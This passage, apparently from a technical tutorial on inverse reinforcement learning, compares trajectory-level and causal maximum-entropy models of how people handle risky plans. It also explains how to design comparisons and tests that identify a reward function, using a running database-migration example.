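Multiplying by the transition probabilities gives unlikely trajectories less weight, but it also makes the model treat people as if they could choose how chance events turn out. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show this in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by moving the probabilities inside the exponential, where each probability T becomes an added term, log T. An event with a 50% chance then lowers the exponent by log 2, or about 0.69, as if a person could make the event happen by giving up that much reward.

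The trajectory version penalises reliance on luck only slightly, even in long plans. Suppose the fast migration has ten stages, each with a 10% chance of losing the records, and the person makes no further choices once it starts. The plan succeeds only 35% of the time. If success is worth 10 and losing the records is worth −20, the plan's expected return is about −9.5. But the trajectory version subtracts only 1.05 from the value of success for needing good luck at all ten stages. It therefore values the plan at 8.95 and predicts that 95% of people prefer it to the slow plan's certain 6.

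### Choosing actions but not luck

Ziebart and colleagues introduced an alternative, maximum causal entropy, in 2010. The entropy of a full trajectory has two parts, one from the person's choices and one from the chance events that follow them. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy includes only the person's choices:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

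where π is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The word "causal", as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains, means that an action can depend on past states but not on future ones. The transition probabilities stay fixed, so the person chooses actions and the environment supplies the luck.

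Maximising causal entropy, while requiring the policy to match the demonstrations on average, leads to a recursion for "soft" values:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a))$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$$

The calculation starts at the last step, where Q is just the immediate reward. V is a soft maximum of the available actions' values, which is close to the best value if one action's value is much higher than the others. One step earlier, Q is the immediate reward plus the average of V over the possible next states. The last line is the Boltzmann formula applied to Q. For a single decision, the recursion gives the same predictions as Boltzmann choice between expected returns.

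The trajectory version has a recursion too, and it differs in one line. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives it as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp(V(s'))$$

The log of an average exponential is never less than the ordinary average, and a single very good outcome can dominate the result even when a terrible outcome is just as likely. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking. For a single gamble, the formula is equivalent to assuming that people have the convex utility function exp(βx). A larger β therefore makes the modelled people both more reliable and fonder of risk, although being reliable doesn't imply liking risk.

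To learn a reward with the causal version, a designer starts with a guess, runs the recursion, and simulates the resulting policy. If the policy crashes more often than the demonstrators did, the designer lowers the reward for crashing. The designer repeats this until the simulated averages match the recorded ones. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Gleave and Toyer show that the procedure follows the same gradient as fitting the weights by maximum likelihood.

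In both versions, V is a soft maximum, so a state with three equally good ways to finish is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than a state with only one. If two first steps lead to equally good endings, but one offers three ways to get there and the other offers one, both versions predict that 75% of people choose the step with three ways. This is the near-duplicate problem again, and it can arise at every step of a long plan.

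### A shortcut with an even chance of disaster

The trajectory version can go badly wrong, as in RiskyPath, an example Gleave and Toyer simplified from one in Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. The trajectory version favours the shortcut if the agent discounts future rewards heavily enough.

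The following adaptation removes the discounting by making a successful shortcut worth 2 and the safe path worth 1. The numbers in this example and in the inferences from it are illustrative, not measurements of anyone's behaviour.

| Trajectory | Chance, given the action | Return | Weight in the trajectory version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 | e¹ ≈ 2.72 |
| Shortcut, success | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 |
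| Shortcut, disaster | 0.5 | −100 | 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0 |

The trajectory version predicts that people take the shortcut about 58% of the time (3.69/(2.72 + 3.69)), even though its expected return is −49. The causal version compares −49 with the alternative's expected return of 1 and gives the shortcut a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²².

Nobody could behave as the trajectory version predicts. Almost all of its 58% consists of successful shortcuts, but a person who took the shortcut every time would succeed only half the time. The prediction gets worse when the imagined person is more reliable, rising to 99% at β = 5. Making the disaster ten times as bad has no visible effect.

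### Inferring a reward from the shortcut

Now run the inference backwards. Suppose people take the shortcut successfully in 5% of recorded runs and the safe path in the other 95%. The designer knows that the safe path is worth 1 and the disaster −100, and wants to find x, the value of a successful shortcut. Under the trajectory version,

$$\frac{0.5\, e^{x}}{e^{1}} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}$$

which gives x ≈ −1.25, when the true value is 2. The −100 outcome has negligible weight in this calculation, and replacing it with −10 or −1,000 would give the same answer to two decimal places. The designer has charged people's dislike of the risk to the good outcome. An agent with the inferred reward would refuse the shortcut even after somebody had made it perfectly safe.

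At these odds, five shortcuts in a row would avoid disaster by luck only one time in 32, though a record like this could also arise because someone had deleted the failed runs. But keeping the failures can lead to an even worse inference. Suppose 73% of people choose the original fast migration, which has a single one-in-ten chance of losing the records, as the Boltzmann model predicts at β = 1. About 66% of the runs are then successful fast migrations, 7% are fast migrations that lose the records, and 27% are slow migrations. A designer who knows that a successful fast migration is worth 10 and a slow one 6, and who fits the trajectory version to these runs, will infer that losing the records is worth about +9.7.

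This happens because the trajectory version treats the losses as something people chose in 7% of runs, and only a high reward can explain that choice. The causal version recovers the correct −20 from the same record because it uses the losses only as evidence of how often people chose the fast plan.

The causal version still needs a sensible β. In the shortcut example, 5% of people take the shortcut and risk −100. A designer who fixed β at 1 would conclude that success was worth about 96, because the model predicts a lower rate for any smaller reward. With the true rewards, a β of about 0.06 fits the 5%. The trajectory version can't fit it with the true rewards, because it predicts that more than a third of people take the shortcut at every positive β.

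The causal version doesn't represent caution either. It values plans by their expected return, so a designer who uses it can still mistake the demonstrator's dislike of risk for a dislike of the outcome. Correcting this would require learning the demonstrator's utility function as well as the reward.

### When the simpler version is sound

If every action has only one possible result, the log and the exponential in Levine's recursion cancel, and the two versions are the same. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal version then gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to exp(return), so a designer can safely use this simpler formula for deterministic tasks. Formulas based on the return of a finished trajectory also suit comparisons of recordings, because the random events have already happened when a person chooses between them. They are unsafe for demonstrations in a random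 environment.

Two common algorithms also rely on determinism. Guided cost learning samples trajectories from a policy and reweights them, which avoids solving the whole planning problem after every change to the reward. It starts from the trajectory formula, so Gleave and Toyer consider it well-founded only for deterministic environments. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a network to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from a policy's, while training the policy to make its actions hard to distinguish. It can start from the causal version, but many of its key results still require determinism.

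Both algorithms are popular because they don't need a model of the environment and can handle tasks too large for the exact recursion, such as controlling simulated robots. But success on tasks with little randomness is poor evidence that they work for risky plans, because those tasks don't test how the algorithms treat bad luck.

Recent work doesn't always make this limitation clear. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the maximum-entropy method handles random environments because it models a full distribution over trajectories. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the trajectory version, with its transition probabilities, as the basis for learning to control industrial processes.

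Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. They correctly explain that the plain exponential form holds only in deterministic environments. For random ones, they multiply it by the transition probabilities and fit the reward by maximum likelihood, the same procedure that gave lost records a value of +9.7. Their section on the method does not present the causal version or warn about risk-seeking.

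The causal version is well established elsewhere. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that people maximise expected reward plus the entropy of their action choices, which gives the same soft recursion. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the causal version is nearly identical, under standard assumptions, to the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Designers modelling demonstrations under uncertainty can therefore use methods from economics as well as robotics.

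### Errors that people repeat

Even the causal version has a weakness when the same person makes many decisions. Once the designer knows the reward and the current state, the person's earlier actions have no effect on the model's prediction of the next one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can take route A, B or C. Route B is best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the designer knows her reward function, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. Most people would expect route A, because habits and biases tend to persist.

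Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Someone who follows this model settles on a way of behaving and sticks to it, so each action tells the designer which policy she probably has. Because J averages over chance events, the model does not let her choose her luck.

How quickly the predictions change depends on a setting, α, which controls how consistent policies are before reward is taken into account. At low values, most policies do nearly the same thing every time they reach a given state. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2 in their experiments. Suppose there are two routes, and always taking A instead of B lowers the total expected return by 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 1, the model first gives route A a probability of 33%. After four days of route A, that rises to 95%.

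Calculating the distribution exactly is impractical for most tasks because there are too many possible policies. Instead, it is approximated with a neural network that turns a set of random numbers into a policy and is trained to produce policies that are varied and high in return. A second network then learns to predict a person's next action from the previous ones.

The Boltzmann policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, neither the Boltzmann model nor a model of optimal play predicted players' actions better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other recordings of human players, though it needed no human data in advance and adapted during a single game of less than three minutes. This is good evidence that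 people's mistakes in the game were consistent, and that treating them as independent noise discarded useful information.

The evidence for better collaboration is weaker. AI partners trained with the new model scored consistently higher than partners trained with the Boltzmann model, but they were playing with a simulated person. Giving the AI partners a memory of that player's earlier actions made little difference, so the improvement may not have come from adapting to individual habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

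In every test the researchers already knew the reward function, and they left reward learning to future work. They expect better predictions to lead to better inferred rewards, which is plausible but unproven. The model should at least reduce false confidence. Suppose a commuter is about 2.7 times as likely to take route A on a given trip if A is the better route than if B is. Treating four trips on A as independent multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 55. If the commuter chose a route once and then repeated it, the last three trips add no evidence and the factor stays at about 2.7. Likewise, a thousand migrations by one cautious engineer are much weaker evidence about the reward than one migration each by a thousand engineers.

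### A check before choosing a version

Before fitting a model, the designer should list what could happen after each action, including severe outcomes missing from the records. The list should reflect what the demonstrator could foresee. For example, a simulator with a fixed random seed produces the same result every time, but running it is still a gamble for a demonstrator who doesn't know the seed.

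The designer next chooses plausible rewards and the intended β, then values each plan both by its average return and by the log of the average of exp(β × return), divided by β. If a plan is equally likely to return 6.9 or 7.1, the two values at β = 1 are 7 and 7.005, so the trajectory version is adequate. For the original fast migration they are 7 and 9.9, a difference large enough to require the causal version. If the designer can't estimate the odds well enough for this calculation, asking people to compare described plans with stated odds is safer than learning from demonstrations.

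If the records include repeated decisions by the same people, the designer should also check whether a person's earlier choices in a situation predict their later choices better than the fitted policy does. If they do, the designer should use a model of whole policies, or at least stop counting each repeated choice as independent evidence.

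## Designing comparisons that can identify the reward

After choosing a choice model, a designer still has to choose which comparisons to ask about, because some can't determine the reward however many people answer them. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, assuming the choice model is right. For risky plans, the designer most needs to know how bad a severe outcome is compared with an ordinary setback, and people's answers to many natural questions can't show this.

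### What unlimited answers can pin down

Suppose a database migration can finish cleanly, finish late or lose the records. If people never make mistakes and choose only between guaranteed outcomes, their answers reveal only how they rank the three, with clean first, late second and lost last. Values of 10, 6 and −20 fit this ranking, but so do 10, 9.9 and −1,000,000. An agent with the first set of values would accept up to a 13% risk of losing the records to avoid finishing late. With the second set, it would refuse any risk above about one in ten million.

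How often people make errors when comparing two options can reveal the size of the gap in value between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, if β is known, Boltzmann comparisons between trajectory segments determine the reward of every step that can occur, whereas noiseless comparisons determine only how the segments rank. If β is unknown, Boltzmann comparisons determine only β multiplied by the reward, which is still enough to show that one gap in value is three times another.

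However, the estimated ratio depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose 73% of people prefer plan A to plan B, and 94% prefer A to plan C. Under logit noise, the gap between A and C is 2.8 times the gap between A and B. The ratio is 2.5 under normal noise, and 4.0 if one answer in ten is random and the rest have logit noise. Comparing B with C helps distinguish these three models, which predict that 85%, 83% and 92% of people, respectively, will choose B. A few hundred answers would be enough to detect that some are random, but telling logit from normal noise would take more than a thousand.

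Noise in people's choices doesn't help estimate the reward of severe outcomes, because almost everyone rejects a certain loss of the records, however bad it is. Lotteries avoid this problem by mixing the severe outcome with a mild one until the choice becomes difficult.

### A standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the designer varies the probability of a bad outcome until the person is indifferent between the gamble and something certain. Suppose someone is indifferent between a migration that will certainly finish late and one that has a 3% chance of losing the records and otherwise finishes cleanly. Write L for how much worse a late finish is than a clean one, and D for how much worse losing the records is. Under expected utility,

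$$L = 0.03 \times D$$

so losing the records is about 33 times as bad as finishing late.

If the person instead weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, she treats the 3% risk as about 8%. Then L = 0.081 × D, and losing the records is only about 12 times as bad as finishing late (taking a clean finish as the reference point and leaving the values of outcomes untransformed). If a clean finish is worth 10 and a late one 6, lost records are worth −123 under expected utility and about −39 under probability weighting. Getting the same answer from more people would not help the designer choose between the two models.

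Varying only the risk of data loss doesn't help much either. With these values and β = 1, the weighting account predicts that 89% of people accept a 1% risk, 50% accept a 3% risk and 18% accept a 5% risk. A designer who assumes people choose by expected return can match all three shares to within about three percentage points by lowering β to 0.66, and so could mistake the weighting for ordinary noise in people's choices.

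The designer should therefore also vary the chance of finishing late, while keeping the three outcomes fixed. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of finishing late and otherwise finishes cleanly. Under expected utility, halving the chance of lateness halves the equally bad risk of data loss, from 3% to 1.5%. With the 1992 weights, a 50% chance counts as 45% and a 3% risk counts as 8.1%. The equally bad risk of data loss must then count as 8.1% × 45%, or about 3.7%, which corresponds to a stated risk of only 0.9%.

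Questions about guaranteed outcomes show whether people avoid a plan because its possible outcome is severe or because they strongly dislike risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a utility curve over total return does not affect choices when every result is certain, because people then prefer the larger return. The designer can therefore ask how many late finishes people would accept to prevent one certain loss of records. The answer measures the reward directly, provided that the penalties for late finishes add up.

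The table shows what each explanation of the 3% answer predicts. The last row uses CVaR with α = 0.62, the value that fitted the earlier migration example, so it averages over the worst 62% of cases.

| Explanation of the 3% answer | Risk of data loss as bad as a 50% chance of lateness | Late finishes accepted to prevent one certain data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.5% | 33 |
| Expected utility with a concave curve | 1.5% | Fewer than 33 |
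| Probability weighting, 1992 values | 0.9% | 12 |
| CVaR at α = 0.62 | 2.4% | 21 |

No two rows are the same, so the two questions together can distinguish explanations that a single gamble can't. The designer would set the risk of data loss between two predictions, for example at 1.2%, and ask people to choose between that risk and a 50% chance of lateness. At β = 1, expected return predicts that 60% of people accept the risk of data loss, and probability weighting predicts 40%. With 100 answers, the majority would favour the wrong one of these two explanations about 2% of the time.

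The question about late finishes measures D in units of L only if every late finish is equally bad. A twelfth in a row might get somebody fired, which would make it worse than the first. The question works best for small, separate setbacks, such as delays to twelve unrelated projects.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Designers can also learn these trade-offs by watching decisions that people make anyway. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse a person who uses some evidence to make a yes-or-no decision that will turn out to be right or wrong. One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's choice reveals how they weigh an unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack only when the diagnosis is in doubt, because every doctor makes the same choice when the test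 results settle it.

Each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own cost, but a single number captures how these costs affect the choice. Laidlaw and Russell rescale the costs so that a wrong "yes" costs c and a wrong "no" costs 1 − c. If q is the probability that "yes" is correct, the best rule is to say yes whenever q is at least c. For the migration, "yes" means choosing the slow plan as a precaution, and q is the chance that the fast plan would lose the records. The threshold c then equals L/D, so a person who switches at 3% has a c of 0.03.

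To learn c, the designer looks for the point at which decisions change. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth once the number of observed decisions m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where p_c is roughly the density of cases close to the threshold. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that c is between 2.5% and 3.5%, which would put D between 29 and 40 times L. If the observed risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the formula requires 738 decisions. If they are spread from 0 to 10%, it requires 74. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

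The result extends to some people who decide badly because they ignore part of the evidence, such as a rushed doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the designer knows which evidence the person uses, the same rate applies. If the designer has to work that out too, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires an extra smoothness condition. Laidlaw and Russell also show that if the designer assumes only that the person's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, c is unidentifiable even with unlimited data.

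These guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that the designer knows how the evidence relates to the truth and that the person minimises expected loss without random errors. If the person overweights small probabilities, the method still finds that she switches at 3%, but the designer would infer a ratio of 33 when the true ratio is 12. The theorem is therefore good evidence that uncertain cases are worth observing, but the designer still needs to vary the odds on both sides.

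### What one environment leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli study a similar problem for plans with several steps. They assume that the designer knows the reward function and wants to learn the utility curve that the demonstrator applies to her total return. Her choices can then depend on what she has already earned. In their example, someone who already has €1,000 might take a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, while someone with no money takes a certain €50. A model in which choices depend only on the current state can't represent this difference.

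The researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step task, given the money collected so far. Ten changed their choices depending on the amount. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and nobody played for the money, but the result suggests that a designer should record what had already happened to people before each decision.

Even perfect knowledge of what someone does in one environment usually leaves many utility curves possible. In the original migration example, with utilities of 0 for lost records and 1 for a fast success, choosing the fast plan shows only that the slow plan has a utility of at most 0.9, so 0.87 and 0.80 both fit. If the risk rises to 15%, someone whose utility for the slow plan is 0.87 switches to it, while someone whose utility is 0.80 stays with the fast one.

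Lazzati and Metelli prove that two curves can explain the same behaviour in one environment yet have no optimal policy in common after either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, an agent that is nearly optimal under one curve can do badly under the other. Imitating the demonstrator's actions directly would avoid this last problem, but it would give the agent no guidance in a new environment.

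Observing behaviour in more environments reduces the ambiguity. If the designer could see every optimal policy under all possible transition probabilities and rewards, only one utility curve would fit. The proof requires at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody can collect that much data, but the proof supports changing the odds and the stakes instead of watching the same task again. Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm that tests whether a proposed curve is consistent with demonstrations from several environments, and another that finds a single consistent curve, though other curves may fit just as well.

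Treating the reward as known is a major assumption, and the researchers describe learning the reward and the utility curve together as the more interesting and challenging problem. One way to approach it is to ask about trade-offs between certain outcomes, such as the question about late finishes, because the answers provide evidence about the reward that doesn't depend on the curve.

### False beliefs about the odds

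All these methods can fail if people have the wrong odds in mind, because a false belief can look exactly like a strong preference, as it did with the lottery ticket. Suppose someone switches to the slow plan when she believes the fast one has a 3% risk of losing the records, but the designer uses the true risk, which is 1%. The designer will conclude that she thinks losing the records is 100 times as bad as finishing late, although she thinks it is 33 times as bad.

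*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a simpler case. A woman walks a long way round to a vegetarian café, perhaps to avoid a doughnut shop that would tempt her on the direct route. Or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she believed the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

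Their method assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, noise and susceptibility to temptation, then updates these probabilities using the person's actions, so it can reach conclusions that counting choices would not. For someone who ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour on her second trip made sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also concluded that she preferred the café.

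That agreement shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble a human observer's, but not that either was right, since the woman was fictional and had no true preference to check. It is more useful for a designer to keep several explanations open and look for an observation that separates them. If the woman takes the same detour after learning that the noodle shop has closed for good, noodles can't be the reason. Similarly, the designer can ask people how likely they think data loss is, give them reliable evidence about the odds, and then ask again about the fast plan. If they now accept it, they had objected at least partly because of how likely they thought data loss was.

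### The limit that no comparison removes

Better questions can separate the explanations a designer has thought of, but they can't rule out every other explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for the case where people may plan in any way at all. They distinguish this problem from two milder ones. The first is that a reward function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, which is harmless because changing them doesn't change which choice is best. The second is that even someone who always acts optimally may not reveal her whole reward function, but watching her in enough environments can resolve this. When nobody knows how rational a person is, watching them in more environments may not help.

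Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about how the person plans, any policy the agent follows could have at least half the largest possible regret, because some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make it that bad.

The strongest objection is to the claim that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help identify the reward. The claim relies partly on an argument, not a proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than an absurd one, such as a person who wants nothing and acts out a fixed script, because the sensible one has to specify human biases in great detail. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the shortest full description of human behaviour includes desires and biases, the fixed script has to contain that description and is slightly longer. The same argument would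 count against physics, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits all the observations, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

This objection weakens the complexity argument but leaves much of the problem unsolved. Unlike a physicist, who can test a theory by its predictions, a designer needs to separate what a person wants from how she falls short of it, and two ways of doing so with opposite rewards can predict exactly the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity doesn't depend on the disputed step. It takes very little extra information to exclude that reversal, but other strange explanations would remain.

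Researchers have therefore looked for assumptions weaker than Boltzmann choice but strong enough to exclude absurd rewards, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. Biases can even help identify the reward once the designer understands them. In *Human irrationality* (2021), an optimist's gamble reveals which reward she wants, while a rational person avoids the danger whichever reward she wants.

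For risky plans, the hardest assumption to justify is which attitudes to risk count as mistakes. By varying the odds, a designer who considers only ordinary valuation rules can show that someone treats a 3% risk as 8%, but not whether that person would want an AI agent to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles much like the money managers' problems. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The designer should therefore record how people weight probabilities separately from the reward, so that people can decide later whether the agent should copy that weighting.

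### People who are still learning

People's answers may also change because they are learning what works. An engineer comparing her first few migration plans may not know which details matter, so her early mistakes are weak evidence of her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from 2026, considers what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning.

If the designer assumes only that the person's average regret per decision shrinks towards zero, the designer can find good actions by predicting that the best action in each state is the one the person last took there. The total loss from following these predictions exceeds the person's own by at most the number of states. The sizes of the differences in reward stay unknown, as they do with noiseless choices between certain outcomes.

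If she instead makes Boltzmann choices and her estimates of value converge on the truth, the observer can recover the sizes by averaging. The method treats the share of times she has chosen each action as its Boltzmann probability and infers the values from it. The effect of her early mistakes fades slowly. Suppose the true gap in value is 1 and β is 1, and she picks the fast plan in 60 of her first 100 decisions and 73% of the time after that. The method estimates a gap of 0.69 after 200 decisions and 0.93 after 1,000.

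The designer must know β to work backwards in this way, and must be right that the respondent is converging on the truth. If the respondent never sees a migration lose records, her estimate of that risk may never improve. Training people on realistic outcomes before asking the main questions takes less effort than waiting for their mistakes to average out. The designer can check whether the training was enough by repeating some early questions later.

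### Letting a model choose the questions

Instead of fixing all the questions in advance, a designer can let the previous answers determine the next one. A common rule is to pick the question with the largest expected information gain,

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(w \mid q)\right]$$

where w is the unknown reward, q is the person's answer, and H is the entropy of the designer's beliefs about w. Suppose the designer thinks that expected return and probability weighting are equally likely to explain the 3% answer. Repeating that standard gamble yields no information, because both explanations predict an even split. Choosing between a 1.2% risk of data loss and a 50% chance of lateness yields about 0.03 bits per answer. Asking whether people would accept 20 late finishes to prevent one certain loss yields almost a full bit, if late finishes really do add up.

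*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this rule to repair rewards a robot has learned from incomplete demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. The robot detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and which don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, starts again with no assumption about how much distance from the person matters, and assumes that irrelevant objects have a weight near zero. The information rule then favours comparisons between options that differ in distance from the person. The robot also tells people which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those.

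In simulations with few questions, the new starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with people, the starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. These results are encouraging evidence for targeted questions, but the tasks involved arranging a robot's movements and didn't require people to weigh the odds of a disaster.

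The explanations would need to change for risky plans. Merker and colleagues model a person who has been given an explanation of one feature as ignoring all the others. If evaluators thought only about data loss, the designer could no longer learn from their choices how much delay they would accept to prevent it, and would have to get that trade-off from the noise model. It would be better to point out the risk of data loss and ask evaluators to weigh it against the delay.

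Information gain also depends on which explanations the designer has included. If every candidate model assumes expected return, the 3% answer already determines how bad data loss is, so the rule assigns little value to asking about a 50% chance of lateness, even though that question could show the assumption is wrong. The designer should therefore choose some questions before collecting any answers and ask them regardless of what the rule recommends.

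### Choosing a set of comparisons

The designer should start with three or four outcomes that people understand well, including the severe one, and describe them in the same words throughout. A few choices between guaranteed outcomes show how people rank them. The designer then looks for the level of risk at which people switch from the risky plan to the safe one. If a person answers without error, seven questions that each halve the range can narrow this level from anywhere between 0 and 100% to within one percentage point. One mistaken answer can send the search the wrong way, so it is best used in a pilot study. The main study can then test risks around the pilot's result, such as 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%.

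The designer then repeats the questions, replacing the safe plan's certain delay with a 50% chance of delay, then a 10% chance, and scaling down the risks of data loss in proportion. Under expected utility, the switching point should fall in the same proportion. If it doesn't, the designer needs probability weighting or another valuation rule. A few choices between certain outcomes, such as several delays or one data loss, help to separate the reward from the dislike of risk.

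About one question in ten should appear twice, well apart and with the options in a different order. If 73% of people choose the fast plan because each answers with independent Boltzmann noise, about 61% will give the same answer both times. If 73% have a stable preference for it, nearly everyone will repeat their answer. These cases need different models, but a single round of answers can't distinguish them. Placing some repeats near the beginning and the end also shows whether people are still learning.

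Some comparisons should include a dominated option, one that is worse in every respect. The gap has to be large, such as between a clean finish and a certain loss of the records, so that the Boltzmann model predicts almost no mistakes. If 3% of the answers are still wrong, about 6% of all answers are probably random, and the designer can include that rate in the noise model instead of only using these questions to exclude careless people.

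Finally, the designer should ask about the same outcomes in several environments. People might judge a migration that they can stop halfway, one that they can't stop, and one that follows a run of late projects. The stated odds and the number of steps at which something can go wrong should vary between them. If losing the records means the same thing in each case, a single value for that loss should explain all the answers.

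## Testing the choice model and measuring the error in the reward

A designer usually holds out some answers at random, fits a model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the held-out answers. This guards against overfitting, but a model can pass the test with the wrong reward. When 30% of people chose the fast database migration, they might have valued lost records at −38.5, or they might have valued them at −20 but inflated the one-in-ten risk. Both explanations predict 30%, so both have an average log loss of 0.61, however many held-out answers to that question the designer checks.

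The two explanations tie on the original questions but make different predictions when the odds change. If the risk is 50% and the alternative is a sure loss of 8, the first explanation predicts that 0.2% of people choose the fast plan, while the second predicts 99%. If the second is right, the first has a log loss of 6.2, about nine times the loss from guessing 50% every time. The original held-out answers could not have revealed this difference because they came from questions with the same odds as the answers used for fitting.

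### Errors in choices, rewards and behaviour

A fitted model can be wrong about what people will choose, what they want, or what the agent should do. Suppose people treat a 10% risk as 12%, so that 60% choose the fast plan over the slow one at β = 1. A designer who assumes people maximise expected return can match the 60% by valuing lost records at −26 instead of −20. The model then predicts the choices correctly, but its value for lost records is wrong by 6. When the actual risk is 10%, the agent still chooses the right plan, because both values favour the fast one. When the actual risk is 12%, the wrong value makes the agent switch to the slow plan and give up 0.4 in expected return.

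Log loss measures the error in predicted choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why the error in a reward function is harder to measure. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number produces a function that is numerically far from the original but ranks policies the same way. A function with tiny rewards is numerically close to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

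They use a STARC distance instead. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect how policies rank, rescale what is left to a standard size, and take half the distance between the results. The STARC distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

The measured error in a reward depends on the odds. When there are only two plans and each reward ranks one above the other, the distance between two rewards is 0 if their rankings match and 1 if they differ. Rewards that value a lost record at −20 and −38.5 both rank the fast plan higher at a 5% risk, so the distance between them is 0, but their rankings differ at a 10% risk, so it is 1. A designer who quotes a single figure for the error in a reward should therefore say which environment it applies to.

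The natural measure of how the error affects behaviour is regret, which is how much return, measured by the true reward, the agent loses by acting on the inferred one. Hong and colleagues don't try to bound regret, because some environments greatly amplify small disagreements between rewards. But a designer who knows roughly what odds the agent will face can calculate regret for those odds under each plausible reward.

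### Simulated people with known biases

Nobody can look up a real person's true reward, so researchers often measure reward errors on simulated people. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan wrote biases into the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

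Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. A rational planner applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge. Each simulated bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Averages the actions, giving better ones exponentially more weight |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales |
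| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the result), then rescales |
| Reward | Prospect-style bias | Replaces a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss with −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Sum of rewards | Attention to extremes | Tracks the most intense reward instead of the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lowers γ, looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically |

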